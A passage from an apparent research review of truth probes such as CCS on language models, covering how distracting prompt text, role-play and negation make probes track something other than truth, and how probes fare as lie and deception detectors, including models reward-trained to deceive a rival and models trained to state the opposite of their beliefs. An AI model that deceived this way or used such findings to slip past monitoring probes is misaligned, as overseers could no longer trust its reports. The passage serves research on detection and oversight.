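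The figures above come from layer 56 of Llama, where the probe separated true from false well on text in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92. Between layers 24 and 30, it performed at chance on such text, so a small effect there would not have shown whether the prompt changed what the model represents as true.

The researchers also tested whether the models would defend the claims. They wrote one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own reply, then had the user respond that many experts disagree. Llama models further trained on 300 in-character answers defended the belief only 14% of the time, and models that were only prompted did so even less often. When asked follow-up questions, the trained models reasoned from the belief 35% of the time. A model that treated these claims as true would presumably defend them and reason from them more often.

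For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly across many subjects. On Llama, they rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Scores for denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of those responsible rose by 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the character's false beliefs after the training in character. The misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. This might be what a change in the model's assessment of truth looks like, but it took further training, not just a prompt.

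Historical characters had little effect on a supervised probe, whereas a conversation about chakras reversed one. Two differences between the studies might explain this. The character prompts contained an identity or biography but no arguments for particular claims, while the conversations contained repeated claims about the topic of the test questions. The studies also measured different things, since Lampinen and colleagues compared the true and false answers to the same question and Sturgeon and colleagues compared two groups of false claims. A role could narrow the gap between the probe's scores for a claim and its denial with little effect on the difference between two groups of false claims. Measuring that gap for each of Darwin's beliefs would make the two studies easier to compare.

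The role-play result suggests that the information a truth probe needs can stay in the same place in the model's activations while the model speaks in character. This is only partly encouraging for CCS, because the probe in that experiment was trained on 1,600 labelled statements. On Gemma, a probe trained on labels remained usable for general facts after a conversation that left many CCS probes below chance, so a supervised probe's stability under a role doesn't establish that a CCS probe would be stable under the same role.

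## Misleading text in the data the probe is fitted on

Misleading text can affect an unsupervised probe if someone adds it to a question after the probe has been fitted, or if it is already in the questions that CCS learns from. In the second case, CCS may learn from the start to detect something other than truth. Nandi and colleagues fitted the frozen probes of 2023 on ordinary prompts, so misleading text could affect those probes only after fitting.

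Labels give a supervised probe some protection against misleading text in the data it is fitted on, because they identify the difference the probe should learn. CCS doesn't use labels, so its vulnerability depends on whether its loss favours truth over other features of the text.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not favour truth. Take any feature $h$ that has the value 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might record whether someone has added the word "banana" to the question or the word "shed". Now define a probe that ignores truth and reports only this feature:

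$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's answer to each question, $\tilde p(q_i)$, is $h(q_i)$. The table compares this probe with a perfect truth probe on two questions whose right answer is "yes".

| Question | Added word | Truth probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Word probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ |
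|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on both questions, but the word probe classifies the claim that Paris is in France as false because the question includes the word "shed".

In a second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any probe whose loss is above zero and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. Their proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss, but the result also holds for the original one, because swapping a probe's two outputs doesn't change the loss. If a probe gives the two texts about cats 0.9 and 0.2, its loss is 0.05 and its answer is "yes". Swapping the two numbers leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to "no", and the same swap can be made for any choice of questions.

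### Why subtracting the means does not prevent it

Subtracting the means makes the problem worse in the two-question example. "Yes" is the right answer to both questions, so the subtraction removes the truth direction, as it does in any dataset where the same answer is always right. It doesn't change the word probe's direction, because the two "yes" texts have opposite values along it, which average to zero. In a balanced dataset, both directions remain.

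It may seem odd that CCS could detect the added word at all, since "banana" appears in both texts of a pair and its effect should cancel. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues, explains how it can fail to cancel. A model may represent a combination of two features along a direction of its own, in addition to representing each feature separately. In a simplified version of their derivation, the difference between the two texts of a pair is

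$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = d + h_i\,e + t_i\,u$$

Here $d$ is the constant difference between ending in "Yes" and ending in "No". The vector $u$ is the contribution of truth, and $t_i$ is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The vector $e$ is the added word's effect on the contrast between "Yes" and "No", and $h_i$ is +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". If both features are balanced, the group means differ by exactly $d$, and subtracting each group's mean leaves a difference of $h_i e + t_i u$.

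The two remaining terms have the same form, so only their size distinguishes them. If $e$ is longer than $u$ and at right angles to it, the pairs differ most along $e$, so the top principal component lies along $e$. CCS also tends towards $e$, because its confidence loss favours directions with high variance.

When the added text is an opinion, $e$ could come from whether the proposed answer matches that opinion. Suppose a prompt says that Alice thinks a film review is positive and then proposes an answer. The proposed answer repeats Alice's word in one text of the pair and contradicts it in the other. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that seems to follow Alice's opinion may be detecting only whether the two words match.

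### Banana, shed and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues fitted probes on prompts with distracting text. They mainly used Chinchilla, a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters, but also T5 and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 starting points in each setting and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

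In the first experiment, half of the film-review prompts had "Banana" added and the other half had "Shed". In the second, each prompt gave Alice's opinion of the review, chosen at random. In the third, the prompt included examples in which Alice identified the topic of a passage correctly unless the passage was about a company, and an explanation that she gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It never gave her opinion of the text in question.

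| Distracting text | CCS on Chinchilla | CCS on instruction-trained T5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | About 50% accurate on the reviews; many runs identified the added word 100% of the time | More resistant, though some runs followed the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Mostly followed Alice after one mention | Followed Alice in some runs after five mentions |
| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half the runs followed Alice on companies | Accurate with and without Alice's bias |

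A score of 50% here means the probe ignores the review. If Alice were always wrong, choosing the probe's better-scoring side afterwards would hide the failure. Refitting CCS on the misleading prompts from 2023 would have carried the same risk.

Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still present, but the distracting text had made something else more prominent. The instruction-trained model was more resistant to this effect, which is encouraging because chat models receive similar training, but repeating Alice's opinion was enough to weaken that resistance.

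Each of the three tests has a feature that makes failure more likely or harder to interpret. The added word came after the proposed answer, at the token where CCS reads the activations, whereas a misleading prefix would be much further from that token. The prompts that stated Alice's opinion also described her as an expert whose answers everybody copies, which makes her answer the natural continuation of "I think it is".

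The implied-opinion test most resembles a misleading prompt, because the same text comes before every question, but it is also the most ambiguous. The completed texts have the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so if Alice always gets companies wrong, a text that attributes the wrong choice to her is true. A probe that matches Alice's answers may therefore be classifying the sentence correctly, even though it gives the wrong topic.

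### Changes of wording

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instructions without adding any opinion or irrelevant word. CCS did poorly on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla when they used a plain prompt, and better when they asked the model for a literal reading and warned it against common myths. The wording had a less consistent effect on the other two models.

Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. The "professor" prompt attributes the answers to a Professor Smith who has received the same instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

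| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The prompt's wording probably made truth easier to find for the methods without labels. Only those methods improved, and judging by the supervised scores, the activations contained about as much information under all three prompts. This is simpler than the proposed explanation that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge itself, as when a model simulates an expert. Either way, the choice of prompt matters, and a developer without labels could not tell from the results which prompt was best.

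Farquhar and colleagues argue that the similar behaviour of CCS and the top principal component is not a coincidence. Two independent methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ should give the same answer on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions, or 68% if both are right 80% of the time. CCS and the principal component agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case. Since the principal component doesn't use the consistency condition, the researchers conclude that the condition contributes little.

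Agreement above that level is weak evidence on its own, because two methods that both track truth would tend to fail on the same hard questions. The agreement also depends on where the activations are taken from. When Schouten and Bloem used Llama-2-7b's activations at the full stop after statements about cities, the top principal component was right 51% of the time and CCS 98%. The second component was right 97% of the time, so the activations did distinguish true statements from false ones, but this was not the largest difference among them. CCS evidently does more than find the largest difference, at least on clean data.

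### From a possible failure to a likely one

The theorems show that a probe with the wrong answers can have a perfect loss, but not whether CCS would ever find it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A CCS probe is linear, so it can detect a feature only if the activations encode that feature, combined with the proposed answer, along some direction. No model will encode an arbitrary list of answers in this way. Which of the encoded features CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the search procedure.

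The theorems refute one argument for CCS, that it must find truth because little else is consistent under negation. They leave open the empirical claim that truth is usually the most prominent contrast in the data. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on smaller open models and found weaker evidence against this claim than the original results gave. Irrelevant words again reduced CCS's accuracy to about chance on Mistral 7B, but Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect than on Chinchilla, and on three models they could not reproduce the effect of her implied opinion.

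With Alice's opinion in the prompts, CCS on Mistral classified only 56% of reviews correctly, even though few of the probes had learned to predict her opinion. Most must have found a direction that tracked neither her opinion nor the review's sentiment. These probes were almost useless, but they would have passed a test for whether a probe follows the misleading opinion.

### Normalising within clusters

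Laurito and colleagues also propose a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two vectors in each pair and cluster the averages. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean "yes" vector from the "yes" vectors and the mean "no" vector from the "no" vectors, then fit CCS as usual.

The average of a pair still reflects the added word, because both texts contain it. The average should contain little about whether the proposed answer is true, because truth's contributions to the two texts have opposite signs and cancel. Clustering therefore separates the questions with "banana" from those with "shed". Within the "banana" cluster, $h_i$ is always +1, so the means differ by $d + e$, and subtracting them leaves only $t_i u$. The table gives per cent accuracy on film reviews with Mistral, first with ordinary normalisation and then with clusters.

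| Distracting text | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |

With clustering, CCS reaches most of the achievable accuracy when Alice states an opinion, but it remains 17 points below the supervised probe when the prompts contain irrelevant words. Clustering unsurprisingly made no real difference with different prompt wordings, since each of those probes was fitted on only one wording and there was no distracting feature to remove.

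The repair also requires the right answers to be balanced within every cluster, not just in the dataset as a whole. Otherwise, subtracting a cluster's means would remove information about truth along with the distraction. Checking this balance requires labels.

### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, using the model before any training as a chat assistant. They took arithmetic word problems with one right and one wrong solution each, and asked whether the first solution was more correct than the second. Then they made one solution in each pair, chosen at random, stand out in one of three ways:

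| What made a solution stand out | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gave the same final answer | More than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Up to 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Up to 2 points |

They attribute the differences to salience, meaning how prominent each feature is in the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the evidence for the explanation is the same accuracies it is meant to explain. The professor's answer also differs from the others because an expert's answer is relevant evidence. A model that gives it weight is not simply being distracted, although the professor was right only half the time in this dataset.

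In the same study, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal component on the problems with the professor. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number for each problem, and the model had to compare it with both solutions to tell which one it supported. Alice's opinion, by contrast, was always either "positive" or "negative", which should form two neat clusters.

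Two other datasets already contained the competing feature, so they needed no added text. LIAR contains political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness, and other properties. The prompt clearly stated which property the question was about.

When the prompt asked whether the political statements in LIAR were accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When it asked whether the news comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. The methods may have failed on LIAR partly because a model of this size may lack the information needed to tell whether many of the statements are accurate.

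One of the probes that followed political leaning was fitted on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Those statements have no political content, so CCS's difficulty on LIAR may not come entirely from the data it is fitted on. In this model, a direction that tracks truth in arithmetic may also respond to a statement's politics. Removing every misleading text before fitting a probe might therefore not prevent this problem when the probe is used.

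### Do activations resist better than outputs?

CCS is appealing because it bypasses the model's output, which raises the hope that methods based on activations resist distractions better than methods based on outputs. Canavan and colleagues compared the two directly. Their output-based methods included the zero-shot answer and "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model labels some questions, then relabels them several times, each time receiving its previous labels as worked examples.

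Neither the methods based on activations nor those that use only the output were reliably better. On LIAR, the only methods that did not favour political leaning were based on activations and combined over a hundred principal components instead of relying on the first. On the news comments, every method, including these, failed except bootstrapped prompting, which uses only the output. The study used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified arithmetic problems, so a poor choice of layer probably does not explain why CCS did no better.

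This differs from the 2023 result on UnifiedQA, where a request for the wrong answer affected a frozen CCS probe much less than it affected the model's output. CCS's advantage over the output therefore seems to depend on fitting the probe on clean data, though the change of model could also explain some of the difference.

The evidence that clean data must also be reasonably balanced is mixed. Canavan and colleagues fitted CCS only on wrong solutions to the arithmetic problems, so subtracting the means should have removed truth altogether. CCS still did at least as well as when fitted on balanced data, and they do not explain why. Fitting it only on correct solutions made it significantly worse, as expected.

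They also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after learning only, or almost only, from safe ones. Only the supervised probe trained on comparisons of numbers exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the methods already performed poorly on balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as text length.

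The summary also warns that such failures could go unnoticed. People want unsupervised methods for questions they cannot answer themselves, so they would have no labels to reveal that a probe has learned political leaning.

### Looking for competing features without labels

Schouten and Bloem's reformulation of CCS offers a partial warning that needs no labels. They replaced the two losses with a single measure of how strongly the two texts of each pair contrast along a direction. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two normalised vectors along a direction $w$ of length 1. The measure compares the variation in the differences between the texts with the variation in the texts themselves:

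$$\mu(w) = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 - \sum_i \left(a_i^2 + b_i^2\right) = -2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

A direction's value is large when the two texts lie far from zero on opposite sides. Finding the directions with the highest values is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The calculation also ranks the directions by eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the contrast.

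The exact solution makes the method more stable without making it much more accurate. On SNLI, where CCS had ranged from 49% to 90%, the top direction scored 82%, slightly below CCS's median of 86%. On COPA and on RTE, another inference dataset, it scored 53% and 50%, which is close to guessing.

The list of eigenvalues is more useful than the top direction alone. On Amazon reviews, where CCS works well, the first value was clearly larger than the rest. On COPA, where sentiment competes with truth, the first two both stood out. On SNLI, the values were spread more evenly. CCS was generally less reliable on datasets where no single value dominated.

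A developer could therefore see from the eigenvalues that a dataset contains several strong contrasts, and distrust the probe. But the developer can't tell from them which contrast is truth. In the worst case, when the misleading feature is very strong and truth is weak, the developer can't detect the problem at all, because one eigenvalue will be much larger than the rest, just as on a good dataset.

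### An alternative that relies on outputs

More recent work on eliciting knowledge without labels has moved away from CCS's approach. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which never looks at activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the score is

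$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}\right) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. ICM starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the labels it finds.

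Models trained this way were right 77% of the time on arithmetic problems, 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. These scores are 10 to 28 points above those of CCS. Training on correct labels gave 78% on the arithmetic problems and 92% on TruthfulQA, so ICM did almost as well without them. The comparison with CCS somewhat favors ICM, because ICM retrains the whole model while CCS fits one linear probe to a fixed model. Even so, the 28-point gap on TruthfulQA suggests that CCS misses much of the knowledge that can be recovered from the model.

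ICM also depends on salience. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, and ICM did no better than guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, because nothing a model learns about good poems would favor the sun, so the result shows a limit of all such methods, not a fault particular to ICM. The tests by Canavan and colleagues are more worrying. They used bootstrapped prompting, a method related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, and its labels followed political leaning on LIAR, as the probes did.

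ICM has a further disadvantage when a prompt has misled the model, because it builds its labels from the model's own predictions, which the prompt corrupts. In the closest thing to a test of this, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B fell only moderately because the search corrected the early mistakes. But the search could revise those labels, whereas a misleading instruction would stay in the prompt throughout.

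## What a correct probe would show about a model that answers wrongly

When a probe gives right answers while the model gives wrong ones, the probe is not simply copying the model's output. To conclude that the probe detects knowledge stored in the model, an experimenter also has to rule out any other signal that matches the right answers on the same questions.

### What a probe fitted on ordinary prompts might track

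A direction that CCS finds to be accurate on ordinary questions might track which answer the model assesses as true. It might instead track the answer the model is about to give, the prescribed answer (the one the prompt asks for), what people commonly write on the subject, or the view of a character the model is playing. The table shows whether a probe tracking each of these would be right about a question the model can answer.

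| What the probe tracks | Ordinary prompt | Prompt requests the wrong answer | Prompt names the wrong answer without requesting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth as the model assesses it | Right | Right | Right, unless the prompt persuades the model |
| The answer the model will give | Right | Wrong if the model complies | Wrong if the model copies |
| The prescribed answer | Right | Wrong | Right |
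| What people commonly write | Right, except on popular misconceptions | As on an ordinary prompt | As on an ordinary prompt |
| A character's view | Right | Right if the character is lying, wrong if it is mistaken | Wrong if the character seems to hold the named view |

High accuracy on ordinary prompts supports all five readings about equally, but some of them predict different accuracies on misleading prompts. When a request for the wrong answer cut UnifiedQA's accuracy to 27%, CCS's accuracy stayed at 80%. A probe that followed the output would have scored 27%, and one that followed the requested answer as reliably as CCS had followed the truth would have scored about 19%. We can therefore reject both readings for that model and prompt.

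The results differ for DeBERTa. CCS accuracy fell below 31% when the prompt named the wrong answer, even though the instructions were still to give the right one, so the probe wasn't tracking the answer the model was instructed to give. It may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give, or the prompt may have led the model to treat the wrong answer as true.

Neither kind of prompt shows whether a probe is tracking the model's assessment or what people commonly write. Separating the two requires questions on which a popular belief is false, such as whether humans use only a tenth of their brains. With film reviews, a probe is unlikely to be tracking what people commonly write, since nobody has written about most of the reviews, but it could still succeed by checking whether the proposed word matches the review in tone.

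Some evidence suggests that a character's view has its own direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that people of a historical character's era believed from false claims they did not. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of their truth probe. But they caution that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

The ambiguity also affects probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates correctness from the model's judgement of its own answer by testing cases where the two conflict. It argues that a probe's ability to predict a property from activations does not show which variable the probe uses.

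### Perfect aliasing

In Jayabahu's game, a model tells an ally a secret value and deceives a rival about it. Jayabahu designed the game to study the ambiguity between the truth and the prescribed answer. In the main version, the prompt randomly assigns a letter to each value and the model replies with a letter, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter goes with which value.

| Secret value | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
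|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally prompts, the secret value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained to predict the secret value therefore gets the same examples and labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the two probes are identical. Testing on more ally prompts can't show whether a probe tracks the secret value or the prescribed answer.

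On rival prompts the two labels are always opposite. Pick one rival prompt at random with secret value 1 and another with secret value 0, and call the probe's scores for them $s_1$ and $s_0$. The AUROC against the truth counts how often $s_1$ is higher, with ties worth one half. Against the prescribed answer, the two groups swap places:

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0), \qquad A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

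One score must be higher than the other unless they are equal, so these probabilities cover every case and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival prompts is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. The 0.1 alone is not enough to conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

To see how large the effect can be, Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely and nearly every ally truthfully. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival prompts together, with the secret value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The ally-fitted probes were still accurate at layer 16 of 42 but began to fail in the mid-20s, which fits the earlier evidence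 that truth probes are less reliable at late layers.

Reversing the ally-fitted scores would have worked almost as well as mixed fitting. Mixed fitting adds a direction trained to put the true value on the same side for both audiences. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mixed probes had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350.

A probe can track the truth even if the truth and the prescribed answer always match in its training data. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, trained on the same game, seemed to deceive rivals about half the time. Jayabahu split the results by secret value and found that each model gave rivals one fixed answer whatever the secret was. Probes fitted to these models on ally prompts had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts, so they mostly tracked the truth.

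On the instructed Llama's rival prompts, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Both were perfect on ally prompts, so both would have passed an ordinary validation test. How often Llama deceived rivals didn't predict the refitted probe's AUROC either. Llama deceived them 80.3% of the time under one instruction and 80.5% under another, but the refitted AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080 respectively.

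CCS has the same ambiguity even though it uses no labels, because on ordinary prompts the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for. Fitting the probe on mixed prompts may not resolve this. It helped Jayabahu because he had labels for the rival prompts, but Mallen and colleagues found that mixing reliable and unreliable contexts made CCS much worse. A developer can still use mixed prompts for testing. When prompts call for the wrong one of two answers, a frozen probe's accuracy against the truth and its accuracy against the requested answer must add up to 100%, so the test shows which of the two the probe follows more often.

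Jayabahu's evidence comes from supervised probes on a single game with one-letter answers. He considers the most important limitation to be that the prompt states the secret, so a probe might just read it back. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. There, mixed-fit probes on an instructed Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version. The study also does not show that perfect aliasing caused any of the probe failures other researchers have reported.

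### Detecting deception and reading the truth

Some of the best results with probes concern deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes then separated honest from deceptive responses in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. This does not by itself show that probes can detect which answer a model represents as true while it gives a wrong one.

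On a yes-no question, a perfect lie detector would reveal the model's assessment. If the model answers "no" and the detector identifies a lie, the model must assess "yes" as true. But a detector can pick up a deceptive situation without identifying which statements are false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on true facts inserted as the model's responses, so the training examples differed in their instructions, not in whether the responses were true. They acknowledge that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception.

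Jayabahu tried a similar procedure on his own game, inserting responses that named neither value and so could not be lies. Probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with AUROCs of at least 0.989. When he tested them on held-out game episodes and held-out instruction wordings together, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The probes could therefore detect an instruction to deceive even when the model had told no lie. A developer might use such a probe to detect a misleading prompt, but it wouldn't provide the right answer.

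A truth probe can also miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without producing false statements. A probe that correctly classified each of their statements as true would not have detected the deception.

Conversely, a model may say something it knows is false without trying to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a prompt in which the user says that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A truth probe should mark that answer as false, but a deception detector arguably should not flag it, since Gemma revealed what it was doing.

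It can also be unclear whether the model still judges the false statement to be false. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this claim, though strong contrary evidence could do it. When the prompts were more obviously fictional, simply telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

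If they are right, a frozen probe that still marked "I am Gemini" as true would be factually correct but wrong about the model's current assessment. The probe might be detecting a fact that the model had stored but no longer treated as true.

Researchers often label lies on the assumption that the prompt doesn't change what the model judges to be true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The rule is practical, and probably sound for simple facts. But an experiment that uses it can't be evidence that the model keeps its knowledge when told to deceive, because the labels depend on that assumption.

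### Failures under negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether truth probes work on statements negated with "not". They used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train supervised probes on LLaMA 30b with statements about animals, cities and other subjects. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on negations of those facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the training data also included the original facts and negated statements about companies.

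| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe unaffected by "not" would have been right on roughly 18% of the negated facts, so the word did affect these probes, but not enough. They had learned to detect something that matched the truth only in affirmative sentences. Jayabahu notes the resemblance to his own result. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

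CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann gave it contrast pairs of a statement and its negation, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 57% across training runs. The loss was close to zero, far below the 0.20 that a probe can reach by giving the same output for every input. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the negation.

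Subtracting each group's mean should make this difficult for a linear probe, because its average score before the sigmoid is then $b$ in both groups. The probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, which lets a probe use differences that remain after the means match. The result may therefore apply less to ordinary CCS, which reached 99% on statements about cities in Schouten and Bloem's test on Llama-2-7b. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and settings, and none worked.

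Their conceptual objection applies more widely. To train a probe with labels, or to test any probe, researchers need statements whose truth is settled. On such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, or believed by most Westerners. Unsupervised probes can train on statements whose truth isn't settled, but training for consistency under negation doesn't single out truth either. Farquhar and colleagues later proved this in a more general form.

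Some rivals on their list are more serious for CCS than others. "Most people believe this" is a strong candidate because, on familiar questions, people usually believe one of the two texts and reject the other. "This is true and commonly believed" is weaker. When few people believe the truth, neither text in the pair has that property, so a probe that tracked it would output 0 for both and incur a consistency loss of 1. CCS would penalise the probe this way only if the data included such questions.

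### What would make a representation a belief

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Reversing his tips can produce excellent forecasts, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, reversing the answers UnifiedQA gives when asked for wrong ones yields 73% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model represents the reversed answers as true.

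But they reject the claim that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, tracking what is true could help a model predict the next word. They regard whether any model does this as largely an empirical question.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

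- Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence requires it to give compatible answers to rephrased, negated and combined statements.
- Uniformity requires the same way of reading it to work across subjects.
- Use requires the model to rely on it in choosing what to output.

Consistency between the two texts of a pair is limited evidence that CCS is coherent, since its loss rewards that consistency. Consistency across rephrasings and conjunctions would be better evidence, because the loss does not cover them. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, a direction whose sign flips with the subject counts as a different way of reading the model. The supervised probe on Gemma failed this criterion when a conversation reversed it on chakras but not on general facts.

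Whether the model uses a probe's direction is the hardest criterion to test, and the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to it. Jayabahu added probe directions to the activations of a Gemma model that he had instructed to deceive rivals, and measured how often it told them the truth when the secret was 1. The mixed-fit direction, which predicted the truth more accurately, moved this rate only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16% and 93%. But he added the same vector to every prompt, so even a large effect might come from pushing the model towards one answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemma used either direction to represent the truth.

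The four criteria don't specify what should happen when a prompt changes the model's view. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can temporarily update its beliefs based on information in a prompt, and they leave open how stable its beliefs should be within a conversation. A probe whose output changed after a persuasive but false passage might therefore still be measuring a belief.

### The case for a probe that is merely useful

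A developer may not care whether a representation is a belief. If a frozen probe gives right answers when prompts make the output wrong, it can help the developer decide which outputs to check, whatever it tracks. Smith and colleagues similarly concede that deception detectors might help with debugging even if they react to role-play. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends using a readout of a model's knowledge alongside other checks in an audit. Usefulness is also part of Herrmann and Levinstein's philosophical standard, which requires uniformity partly because researchers would have little use for a representation they had to find again for every subject.

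This is a good reply to someone who demands proof of belief before anyone uses a probe. It works less well as a reason to ignore what the probe tracks, because developers will apply the probe to prompts that nobody has tested, where the competing interpretations predict different results. A probe that tracks what people commonly write might stay accurate whenever a prompt asks for a wrong answer and still fail on questions that people commonly get wrong. Those are the questions for which Burns and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need human labels.

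A probe that works on one kind of false answer may also fail on another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts made the models lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

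### Controls for a convincing test

The rival readings and the problems of earlier experiments suggest what a stronger test of CCS would need.

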